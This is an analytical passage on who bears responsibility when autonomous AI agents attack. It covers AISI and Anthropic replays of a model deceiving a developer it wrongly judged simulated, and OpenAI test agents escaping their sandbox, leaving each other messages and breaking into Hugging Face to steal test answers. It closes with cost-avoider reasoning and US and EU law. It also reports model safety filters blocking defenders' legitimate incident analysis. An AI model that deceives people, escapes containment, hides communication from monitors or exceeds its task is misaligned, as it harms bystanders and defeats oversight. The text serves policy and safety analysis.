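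Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for believing that the developer was simulated. Its most common reason, given in 90 per cent of its answers to that question, was that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude. Many human programmers keep such a file because they use Claude to write code. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one supported the conclusion that the developer was not real. They call this motivated reasoning, and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task. They admit that their evidence for this is indirect, since they do not know how Anthropic trained the model.

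### Anthropic's replays

Anthropic ran its own replays of the same attack, and its results at first appear to contradict AISI's. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays from early points in the record. When Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that its actions might harm real people, the share fell to 13 per cent. In AISI's replays, information about harm seems to have made no difference.

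Timing probably explains much of this. AISI's replays began when the attack was already under way, and Anthropic's results from the middle or late stages were much like AISI's. In replays from those stages, the model stopped by itself 2 per cent of the time, and 5 per cent of the time when the record showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic hypothesises that an attack gathers a kind of momentum, which fits a finding by AISI. When its researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of an attack, the model became more likely over time to answer that the developer was simulated, although it had usually seen evidence to the contrary.

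The early edits also changed the model's own reasoning, whereas AISI's edits changed facts in a summary, and neither team's results separate the effect of this difference from the effect of timing. A model may be more likely to act on a statement that appears to be its own reasoning. Testing this would require placing the same statement in the reasoning in some runs and in the summary in others, at the same stage of the attack.

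Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic still called the behaviour a severe form of dishonesty and had not seen a model deceive real people in this way before. Anthropic considered the overreach somewhat less serious than in the PyPI case, because the model had tried permitted methods first and the faulty prompt had made success nearly impossible.

The two organisations disagree about why newer models do better. Anthropic found that the newer models began the attack in 0 to 13 per cent of replays, and suggests that better alignment training may have helped. AISI saw a similar improvement in 100 separate simulated scenarios, where Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3 per cent. But the newer models also suspected much more often that somebody was testing their alignment, so AISI cannot tell whether they have become more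 careful of other people or better at recognising a test.

### Knowledge without a settled intention

The replays are good evidence that Mythos 5 had the relevant facts and could draw the right conclusion from them. That probably meets Google DeepMind's definition of "knowingly", which requires only that the system could in principle have predicted the reason for the harm. The behaviour would also be hard to call a mistake, since supplying the missing facts did not correct it.

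The answers are weaker evidence that the model had drawn that conclusion while it was attacking, because they came from separate runs in which somebody asked, and nobody asked during the task. Across the models, between 11 and 57 per cent of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people. Similarly, a driver might admit, if asked, that the car ahead is too close, but be thinking only about being late. Courts often treat people who deliberately avoid learning an awkward fact as if they knew it. Mythos 5 had the fact available and explained it away, which may be worse, but nobody has shown that it did so deliberately. The researchers also relied on the model's written reasoning and answers, which may not reflect what produced its behaviour.

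Intention is even less settled. Everything Mythos 5 did was directed at solving the exercise, and Järviniemi and colleagues think that finishing the task was the most likely source of its biased reasoning, though they find this difficult to analyse. Philosophers often distinguish harm that a person uses as a means from harm merely accepted as a side effect. The clinic's closure was a side effect, since the thief's agent would have been just as successful if the clinic had stayed open. Deceiving the developer was a means, because the plan could work only if he believed the lie. So if Mythos 5 has intentions at all, it intended to deceive him. Ayres and Balkin would deny that it has any, and the replays cannot settle the question, because a system without intentions might behave in the same way if training had shaped it to finish tasks.

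The models' stated reasons for stopping are a little more informative. In the 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5's reasons for not completing an attack were mostly practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. Claude Opus 5's were mostly that the attack was out of bounds or harmful. An operator who learned this would have grounds to expect Mythos 5 to complete more attacks on a network where accounts were easy to open, whatever he believed about its mind.

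An operator does not automatically know what the agent knows. AISI's staff learned of the attack only when a security alert led them to check the records. Civil courts often treat a company as knowing what its employees know, and a court could extend that rule to agents. The thief would then count as having known about the clinic as soon as his agent opened a file naming it, and the harm would count as one he foresaw, not just one he could have foreseen. But courts justify the rule partly by the employee's duty to report important facts to the employer, and the thief had set up his agent so that it would not need to contact him while he slept.

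## Which party could have prevented the harm?

What the payroll thief knew about the clinic affects how much to blame him, but it doesn't help the clinic if this happens again. Besides the thief, at least five parties could have acted to prevent the harm: the developer of the model, the company that rented him the server, the firm that maintained the payroll software, the clinic itself and the state. Each label for the harm, whether misuse, accident or structural risk, points to different parties.

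### From labels to duties

Someone who calls the theft misuse will want to deter the thief or keep him away from the agent. Police and courts are responsible for deterrence. Keeping him away is mostly the developer's job, and involves checking who the customers are, training the model to refuse criminal work and closing accounts. These measures alone would not stop a model from shutting down bystanders' machines while working for honest customers, and the clinic would still share a server with a firm that reuses passwords.

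Calling the harm an accident or misalignment puts the main duties on the developer, who should train the model to stay within its task, test it before release and contain it during the tests. Anyone who lawfully runs an agent also has a duty to contain it. But nobody can expect a thief to contain his own agent, so this label leaves out the police, the identity checks and the old password.

On the structural view, the duties fall on those who can change conditions for everybody. Legislators can set the same minimum rules for all developers, so that a careful company doesn't lose customers to a careless one. Software makers can fix flaws and get the fixes installed. Governments can help organisations that cannot afford good defences, such as small clinics. This view leaves out individual decisions, such as whether to stop a test when an alarm goes off.

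### Changing one condition at a time

The counterfactual test can show which of these duties would have mattered in a real case. The test must consider only changes the party could have made at the time, since perfect defences would stop any attack. The table applies it to three recorded cases. The answers are judgements about the particular harm, not the general level of risk.

| Condition changed | Espionage campaign | exploit_agent | Hugging Face attack |
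|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | Yes, but a state sponsor could have assigned another team | Yes, but nobody has identified the operator | Probably not, if another company had run the same test the same way |
| The model's willingness | Perhaps | Perhaps not, since some models ran locally | Probably |
| The provider's monitoring | Probably, if it had worked sooner | Perhaps | Probably, if somebody had acted on the alarm |
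| The supply of computing and accounts | Probably not for long | Probably not for long | Perhaps |
| The target's defences | Probably, at any one target | Probably | Probably, at Hugging Face |

Earlier detection by Anthropic was probably the best chance of preventing harm in the espionage campaign. All of Claude's work passed through the company's service, and Anthropic ended the operation there once its monitoring flagged it. Refusals would have slowed the group, but it had the skill to do more by hand and could have tried another model. It could also have replaced closed accounts. The group broke into only a handful of its targets, so the defences of the others may have held. But Anthropic's ban may have interrupted some attacks, and others must have failed because Claude invented credentials.

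exploit_agent depended on websites that nobody had repaired. As Otto explains, the system found weaknesses by continuously comparing widely used programs before and after their makers released a repair, so a repair already existed when each attack began. A site that had installed it would have been safe from that attack, whoever the operator was and whichever models the system used.

Installing repairs in time is hard. Verizon's 2024 review of data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days to repair half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. A school or local newspaper without technical staff has little chance against a system that starts work on an attack as soon as a repair comes out. But the maker of the web software, or the company that hosts the site, can install the repair on thousands of sites automatically. So even when the outcome depends on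 the target's defences, another party may be better placed to improve them.

The other changes seem less likely to have prevented the harm from exploit_agent. If the commercial models had refused, the system might have continued with models on the operator's own machines. Nobody outside Google knows which models did the hardest work, so a refusal could have hindered the operator a great deal or hardly at all. A commercial provider would also have seen only the requests sent to its own service.

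### Six weeks at OpenAI

The Hugging Face attack is the easiest of the three to examine, because OpenAI published a detailed chronology. By 26 May 2026, agents in training had reached the internet through Artifactory, a program OpenAI ran internally to supply them with software. They had also begun using it to leave messages for one another. An internal team noticed some of this around the same time.

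On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. A week later the agents' activity put Artifactory out of service, and responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took it offline on 5 July, blocked the routes they knew about and resumed the hacking evaluations on 7 July. The next day agents began to get out again through a different flaw. They broke into parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July.

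Stopping the run in June would probably not have been enough, because OpenAI interrupted the activity on 5 July and the agents got out again within days. Keeping the tests paused until no agent could reach the internet through Artifactory would probably have worked. That would have delayed research, but the company later accepted slower research when it announced strict new controls in its first public statement (OpenAI, 2026).

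Better monitoring was a second way OpenAI might have prevented the harm. OpenAI ran the evaluation without its product safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. It concluded in its technical report that those safeguards would have flagged the incident as unsafe. A monitor that only alerts staff doesn't have to interfere with the model, so OpenAI could probably have kept one running without spoiling the measurement. But an alert helps only if somebody acts on it, and the response on 27 June is a reason to doubt that anyone would have.

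The effect of changing the model's willingness is less clear. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, who denied that the agent had run amok: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." If Woodward is right, a more obedient model would have behaved no better. However, OpenAI had asked its models to solve exercises, and they broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers. A model could be willing to hack a practice target but unwilling to hack anything else.

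That kind of restraint matters more if containment is unreliable. *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026) reported that laboratories could no longer guarantee that their agents would stay contained, and that researchers did not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. Removing restraints also has a greater effect as models improve. *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios, 2026) noted that models were becoming more capable of long hacking operations, particularly without the safeguards meant to restrict them.

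No supplier could have cut off the agents' computing power, because OpenAI owned or controlled it. One agent found the login details of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. Cancelling those logins would have forced the agents to find another way in, which they had by then shown they were good at. Hugging Face's team detected the intrusion and stopped it before anyone there knew whose agents were responsible. Stronger defences at Hugging Face might have kept the agents out of its systems, but not out of the accounts they entered on four other services.

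### How much hosted safeguards can stop

exploit_agent used commercial models and local ones, which raises the question of how much developers can prevent across all attacks. Call a model hosted if a developer or cloud company runs it, and local if the operator does. Let h be the share of attacks that use hosted models, and b the share of those attacks that the hosts' safeguards stop. Then:

share of all attacks prevented ≤ h × b

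Suppose that 80% of attacks use hosted models (h = 0.8) and that safeguards block 75% of those (b = 0.75). Developers then prevent at most 60 in every 100 attacks. If h is only 0.3, the same safeguards prevent at most 22 or 23, and even perfect safeguards would prevent no more than 30. Both values of h are invented, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of the real one.

The product is an upper limit because a blocked attacker can try again with a local model. If half of the blocked attackers do so and succeed, the 60 falls to 30. The share h also depends on b, since strict safeguards give attackers a reason to leave hosted models. The formula ignores refusals trained into downloadable models, but attackers can remove those. It also counts attacks rather than damage, so if the strongest models are available only through hosts, safeguards on them could prevent a larger share of the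 harm than of the attacks.

A system like exploit_agent should count towards h only if it could not have continued without the commercial models. If losing them would only have slowed it, safeguards on those models would not have stopped it, and it should be counted with the local attacks.

The value of b depends on every company that hosts a capable model, so one careful developer cannot raise it much. *CARLIY0S*, by Straiker, a company that sells security for AI agents, describes a criminal campaign that used Grok, Kimi and Claude against Latin American banks.

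Identity checks fail when an attacker uses a victim's account. SecurityBrief US described an intrusion in which the attacker got into a company's cloud account with an access token left exposed on GitHub. The attacker then switched on AI services, set up computers and asked for a larger allowance of graphics chips. A cloud company can still notice a sudden request for chips, and Google disrupted several campaigns of this kind by disabling accounts and other resources.

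In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues demonstrated a worm that devises a separate attack for each machine it targets and runs openly downloadable models on the machines it has taken over. It needs no account that a developer could close and no rented computer that a supplier could switch off, so prevention depends almost entirely on the owners of the targeted machines and the makers of their software.

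### The cheapest cost avoider

In each of the three recorded cases, more than one party could probably have prevented the harm. The counterfactual test doesn't narrow them down, because it covers everyone who could have prevented the harm by acting differently. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi offered a way to choose between them in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. The law should therefore usually place the cost of an accident on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply, the "cheapest cost avoider". That party then has a reason to take precautions whenever they cost less than the harm.

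The payroll case, with invented figures, shows how the comparison works. Suppose a clinic in this position has a 5 per cent chance each year of a two-day closure that would cost it $40,000, an expected loss of $2,000 a year. A second server costs $1,200 a year and removes the risk. Alternatively, the developer can spend $5 million a year on training its model to leave bystanders' systems alone, which halves the risk for every organisation in the clinic's position.

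| Precaution | Yearly cost per organisation | Expected harm that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Second server | $1,200 | $0 | $1,200 |
| Training, shared among 10,000 organisations | $500 | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| Training, shared among 50,000 organisations | $100 | $1,000 | $1,100 |
| The same, if half of the attacks it prevents happen anyway with another model | $100 | $1,500 | $1,600 |

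If 10,000 organisations are at risk, the firm that owns the server is the cheapest cost avoider. If 50,000 are at risk, the developer is, because the same training protects more of them. But if half of the attacks that training would have prevented happen anyway because operators switch to another model, the firm is again the cheapest cost avoider. The answer can therefore depend on the number of potential victims and the availability of other models, even when the thief and his agent act in the same way.

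Calabresi was mainly concerned with activities that people want to continue, such as driving. Applied literally to theft, the principle would choose the thief in every row, since society loses nothing if he stays at home, but a thief who expects to escape will not respond to the threat of liability. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff asked which party is best placed both to compare the costs and to act on the comparison. For crime, that means punishing the thief where possible and then looking for the cheapest avoider among the parties who will respond to liability.

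On that reading, OpenAI was clearly the party best placed to prevent the Hugging Face attack. It knew what it was testing, had seen its agents reach the internet before, and had a monitor that would have detected the danger, while Hugging Face did not know which model was attacking it. For exploit_agent, the makers and hosts of web software seem best placed to prevent the harm, because one automatic update can protect thousands of sites. The espionage campaign is harder to decide. Anthropic could watch all of Claude's work in one place, but large companies and government agencies can also afford good defences, and they need those against spies who don't use Claude.

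The cheapest-avoider principle has two weaknesses here. It works best when one party's precaution is enough, but the cheapest protection may require more than one party to act, as when a maker releases a repair and the owner lets it install. The principle can also pick a party that has no money. If a clinic is the cheapest avoider but cannot afford a second server, making it pay for the harm will produce neither the server nor much compensation. The state can then pay for the server and leave the clinic to install it.

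### Four layers and who carries them out

No single measure would have been reliable in all these cases, so defenders against highly autonomous attacks can arrange their measures in four layers: delay, defend, detect and disrupt. Each layer requires action by different parties.

| Layer | Purpose | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Keep the most dangerous abilities from attackers for longer | Developers guard model files and give vetted defenders access first |
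| Defend | Leave attackers fewer weaknesses | Software makers and system owners; governments, for owners who cannot pay |
| Detect | Notice an attack before it succeeds | Developers, for hosted models; cloud companies, payment firms and targets, for local ones; a public body that combines their reports |
| Disrupt | Cut off an attack in progress | Cloud companies and internet providers; police and courts, often in several countries |

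Limiting how fast data can leave the building could stretch the theft of a leading model from days to months, because the model's files are so large. The scaffolding is tiny by comparison and much harder to guard. The delay ends once a similar model is free to download, and how much it helps depends on what defenders do before then.

AI can speed up part of the defence. In a 2025 competition held by DARPA, an American defence research agency, AI systems found 86 per cent of the flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 68 per cent, at an average of 45 minutes and $152 a task. But a repair only helps once the owner installs it. A hospital cannot easily switch off its medical systems for an update, and small utilities and clinics are unattractive customers for companies that sell security tools. The best argument for public funding is that the market will probably neglect the organisations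 that most need help.

Detection is harder when an agent runs on a local model, because the signs are scattered across companies. One company may receive an unusual order for computing, another may process a strange payment, and a third may find that an agent has touched a decoy. Each may see too little to recognise an attack. Cloud companies could learn more about their customers, since many basic checks show little more than whether the customer can pay.

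Disrupting an agent is easiest early on. Closing one account harms few other people, while cutting the power to a data centre would also cut off every lawful customer who uses it. Once an agent has copied itself to several countries, the authorities in one of them cannot shut it down alone. Much of this is untested against agents that can keep up an attack for months.

One layer of protection can hinder another. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the records of the attack, the safety filters of several leading models blocked the work because they could not distinguish it from an attack, according to Richard Werner, a consultant at the security company Trend Micro, in TechRadar's *When the attacker has no human left to catch*. The team used a less restricted open-weight model instead. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison considered the incident the best evidence yet that unequal access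 to models was making software harder to secure. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its programme for vetted defenders. A developer that restricts a model to delay attackers should therefore vet likely victims for access beforehand, because they cannot wait for approval during an attack.

These four layers are meant for people facing a hostile agent. A company testing its own agent also needs internal precautions, including real isolation, a monitor the agent cannot alter and someone with the authority to stop the run.

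### If each party waits for the others

One objection to shared duties is that they weaken each party's sense of duty. The developer may assume that the target will install security patches, while the target assumes that the developer's filters will stop the agent. This could cancel the benefit of having several layers of defence. Suppose three parties each independently stop half of the attacks that reach them. Only one in eight (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) gets through all three. If each party relaxes because of the others and stops only a fifth, about 51 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) get through, slightly more than the 50 per cent that would get past a single party that stopped half.

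OpenAI's chronology suggests the worry is realistic even inside one company. One team saw the agents' messages in May, the staff on call saw an alert in June, and in early July the leaders responsible for incidents still did not understand what the messages meant. The tests continued while several groups each had part of the evidence.

Making one party solely responsible would not solve this. If that party were the developer, nobody would have a duty to act against attacks that use local models. If it were the target, OpenAI would have had less reason to fix its test environment. Werner also objected to the excuse that the AI acted on its own. In his view, a company that builds an autonomous system, tests it with reduced constraints and fails to contain it has made three decisions and is accountable for all of them. Building the system and reducing its constraints are decisions, but failing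 to contain it may be an oversight. Restarting the tests on 7 July was also a decision.

A better answer is to give each party a clearly separate task. The software maker would release the repair, the host would install it within a fixed number of days, and the developer would review an alert within a fixed number of hours. An outsider could check whether each had done so. One party's failure should not excuse another's, so a host that left a known flaw open for two months would remain responsible even if a developer's filter had also failed. The law already imposes some but not all duties of this kind.

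The parties also need to avoid failing for the same reason. A cover story that deceives the model may also deceive a monitor that reads the same text, in which case the monitor adds little protection. OpenAI similarly concluded after its own incident that controls for prevention, detection and mitigation must be independent of one another.

Fixed tasks and deadlines have no effect on a party that nobody can reach, such as the unidentified operator of exploit_agent or a developer abroad who publishes a capable model with weak safeguards. The other parties have to plan as though that party will do nothing.

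## How the law assigns responsibility for an agent's attack

A law that imposes a duty must specify what triggers it. For attacks by AI agents, legislators can base the trigger on what a person intended, what a developer could have foreseen or what the system did. This choice largely determines whether the operator or the developer is responsible for the harm, and in some cases whether anyone is.

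### Hacking laws and the intention to get in

Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main American law against hacking, liability depends on a person's state of mind. Anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information from it commits an offence. Three further offences concern damage, which includes making a system unavailable. The most serious is to send a program or command and intentionally cause damage. The next is to break in intentionally and recklessly cause damage. The least serious is to break in intentionally and cause damage and loss, even if the intruder never considered the damage.

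The payroll thief intended to break in, so for the least serious offence a prosecutor would not have to prove that he knew about the clinic. If the prosecutor proved recklessness, the thief could face up to five years in prison, because the damage could have affected patients' care. His best defence is that the machine belonged to an outside firm, and he never asked the agent to enter that firm's network. A prosecutor could reply that the thief wanted the agent to get into whatever stood between him and the wages. Under a form of innocent agency, federal law also punishes anyone who wilfully causes a criminal act as if he had performed it himself.

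Robert Morris tried a similar defence after his worm spread in 1988, arguing that the government had to prove he meant to cause damage. In 1991 a federal appeal court held that, under the Act's wording at the time, the government only had to prove he intended the access.

The Act is much less useful against OpenAI. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies, who thought a foreign state would probably have broken the Act if it had intentionally done what the agents did to Hugging Face. But OpenAI's staff wanted their agents to hack practice targets, and the Act doesn't make it an offence to get into a stranger's computer recklessly. A prosecutor would probably have to show that someone at the company knew where the agents were and let them carry on. The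 same applies to the researcher whose ARTEX agent strayed into WorkOS.

Some state laws cover people who deliberately avoid learning what their software does. A section of California's spyware law (State of California, *2023 California Code*, 2023) applies to anyone who puts software on a consumer's computer for certain deceptive purposes "with actual knowledge, with conscious avoidance of actual knowledge, or willfully". An operator who sets up an agent so that he won't learn what it installs fits "conscious avoidance" better than "intentionally".

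Victims can also sue under the federal Act, but they can sue only the person who violated it. The Act expressly bars suits for the negligent design of software, so a company that an agent has robbed cannot use the Act to sue a developer whose only fault was training the model badly.

### What SB 53 counts as catastrophic

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places its duties on developers, whether or not they intend harm. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

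Those large developers must publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk" and then follow it. The law defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count. The model must also have done one of three things:

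- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The second item is the closest American law comes to describing an attack by an agent. Legislators defined it by what the conduct would have been if a human had done it, so they did not have to decide whether a model can have a guilty mind. But theft and murder both require an intention, and a court would still have to imagine one for the hypothetical human. Cyberattacks are easier because the law lists them without any comparison to a human.

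In the 2025 espionage campaign, people approved each escalation, which is arguably meaningful supervision. If such an attack did $2 billion of damage, the second item's wording about oversight might oddly exclude it, even though the item would cover an identical attack without those approvals. The misuse view treats a thief who supervises his agent the same as one who sleeps while it works, but SB 53 can treat their agents differently because it regulates the developer and focuses on what models do without supervision.

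The thresholds also exclude nearly every recorded incident. The Cairn campaign broke into about 100 companies' sites, so it would pass $1 billion only if the damage averaged more than $10 million a site and a court treated the whole campaign as one incident. NotPetya is commonly estimated to have cost about $10 billion, so an attack on that scale would qualify if an agent ran it.

### Why OpenAI reportedly did not have to report the attack

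SB 53 gives developers 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident". If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident.

| Kind of incident | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers set in training), or changes or steals them, and a person dies or is injured | No known injury |
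| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Almost certainly not, as the known damage is far below $1 billion |
| The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured | Control lost, but no known injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

According to KQED, OpenAI did not have to report the attack because the law covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The law's text is less clear on both points. The fourth kind of incident requires no injury. The exclusion applies only to that kind, and only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, while OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking.

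Even so, OpenAI may have had no duty to report, because the agents got out by exploiting a flaw in its software, which, like picking a lock, doesn't deceive anyone. The messages they left for one another might count as deception if the agents meant to hide them from monitors. No court has ruled on this. OpenAI did tell Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities.

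A report would not necessarily have made the incident public either, because incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law and the state's first anonymised summary is due in 2027. California does require companies to disclose data breaches, so a company whose data an agent steals may have to disclose the theft publicly even if the agent's developer does not have to.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers it strong but that the work is unfinished. An earlier Wiener bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill, and SB 53 passed only after its supporters weakened it to overcome industry opposition. The legislature's opening statement in SB 53 mentions "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but the duties in the law don't include a general obligation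 to take such care. SB 53 leaves all other legal duties in place, so California can still sue under older laws.

### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally had a broader reporting duty. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to report certain events that showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. One such event was a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", so OpenAI would very probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought its definitions close to California's.

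The European Union's AI Act relies more on foresight. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as a use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The phrase applies to the risk assessments for what the Act calls high-risk systems, such as software for sorting job applicants. On its face, the definition covers the payroll thief, since developers can easily foresee that people will steal, but a general-purpose agent does not count as high-risk just because a thief could use it.

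A separate part of the Act covers the models that agents run on. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, which include "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public safety, and must report serious incidents. Serious harm to property can count as a serious incident, with no minimum of 50 victims or $1 billion. It is unclear whether stealing a company's test answers is serious enough. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed, sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

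| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Usual deadline for reporting | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
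| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

The EU's high-risk rules, including those on foreseeable misuse, were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone the main ones to December 2027. The RAISE Act also came too late to cover any of the 2026 attacks. The rules most likely to cover them were therefore SB 53 and the EU's rules for general-purpose models, and neither clearly required a report on the Hugging Face attack.

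### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws, both much older than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law forbids interfering with something the whole community shares, such as clean air or a clear road, and the state argues that the safety of computers connected to the internet is shared in this way.

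No court has ruled on California's allegations. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports that the state alleges hundreds of agents escaped a controlled research environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports the allegation that some 1,200 agents used a shared message board and about 700 of them then carried out roughly 17,600 actions against Hugging Face. The number of actions matches Hugging Face's reconstruction from its logs.

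California also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Outsiders cannot judge how serious most of those incidents were. The state accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details and of answering its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, describes this as an accusation of obstructing the investigation. The California Department of Justice had announced one of the subpoenas at the end of September, as part of a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident, in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

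The state wants a court to order OpenAI to end the alleged nuisance and give up any gains, and to fine each defendant $2,500 for each violation. The caption lists penalties and court orders, not damages, which compensate a victim. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) nevertheless describes the suit as seeking monetary damages.

The size of the fine depends on what counts as a violation. The suit names two OpenAI entities, and each would be fined $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation by each entity, the total would be $400,000. If each of the 17,600 actions counted, it would be $88 million. A judge could also count the customers whom OpenAI allegedly misled, which might give a far larger number. Unless the count is very high, the court order would matter more to OpenAI than the fine, because it could change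 how the company tests its models.

Barmann reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, complained that the suit seemed to target only OpenAI, although every leading laboratory had recognised the same problem. Pusateri called the incidents "misalignment", said that the company takes it seriously, and promised to keep working with the attorney general on industry-wide safety standards. The company also pointed to its published reports and the safeguards it had strengthened.

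### "Entirely foreseeable"

In its central argument, California alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", and that reporting on it and OpenAI's own statements "evoked science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems run amok". If the attack was foreseeable, the important cause was the decision to run the test rather than a system going rogue.

California alleges that OpenAI knew that its models could find new weaknesses and carry out attacks alone, and that they often take destructive or deceptive actions to finish a task. The state says OpenAI nevertheless removed the safeguards it puts on released models, ran the tests in an environment with exploitable flaws, and "ignored or missed" signs that agents had got out. It attributes all this to a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

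This argument is consistent with the state's allegation that these models "do not behave predictably", because it is enough to foresee the kind of harm, as in ordinary claims for damages.

OpenAI could answer that expecting an agent to reach the internet is different from expecting it to attack another company. The best evidence against that answer is the agents' alleged earlier conduct. According to EconoTimes, California alleges that in May and June they uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a public repository of software for programmers, and made about 17,000 edits to the site DseWiki. RubyGems stopped accepting new users for several days in May and removed more than 500 packages. If OpenAI knew of this, it had seen its agents interfere with outsiders weeks before July. If it did not know, the state would have to show that a careful company would have noticed, which is harder to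 prove but still an argument about foresight.

The importance of foresight also depends on the claim. The state can win on misleading business practices by showing that OpenAI's assurances about secure testing were likely to deceive people, whatever the company expected its agents to do. Public nuisance may require more, because in a 2017 lead paint case a California appeal court required proof that the manufacturers actually knew of the danger when they promoted the paint. That may be why the complaint alleges both that OpenAI acted "knowingly" and that it should have foreseen the attack.

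Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), a partly AI-written summary of the complaint, also reports an allegation that OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework calls for. SB 53 penalises a large developer for failing to follow its published safety plan, even if no incident was serious enough to report. This failure is easier to prove than foresight, since a court only has to compare the company's conduct with its plan.

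The dispute resembles the argument over Krueger's terms. Pusateri's word "misalignment" describes the model's behaviour, and the claim that every laboratory has the same problem is structural. Both may well be true. Rohin Shah objected that structural language can work as an excuse, and California is in effect making the same objection in court. But the state's account is also incomplete, because Anthropic's models broke into real systems during tests too, and changing the culture at one company would leave part of the problem in place.

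California also argues that people who rely on computers "should not be forced to take steps and bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments. This is a reasonable claim about who is to blame for the Hugging Face attack, but it would achieve little as a general policy, because hospitals and shops need the same defences against criminals whom California cannot sue.

### Fifteen attorneys general and OpenAI's own proposal

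On 3 August 2026, before California sued, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues from other states, including Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They warned that the company "may have violated State and federal law", including consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, but they did not name particular statutes or sue.

In their letter, the attorneys general also argue from press reports that OpenAI had reason to foresee the attack. They list warnings it allegedly had before July: an agent had left notes explaining how to escape internal limits, monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests, and employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from the tests. The attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve 11 kinds of records and protect whistleblowers. They also asked it to stop all tests of advanced hacking until it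 could show that it could run them safely.

That last request would prevent a repetition more reliably than a fine, but developers use such tests to find out how dangerous a model is before they release it. A long halt could lead them to release models without measuring their hacking ability, unless they delayed the releases too.

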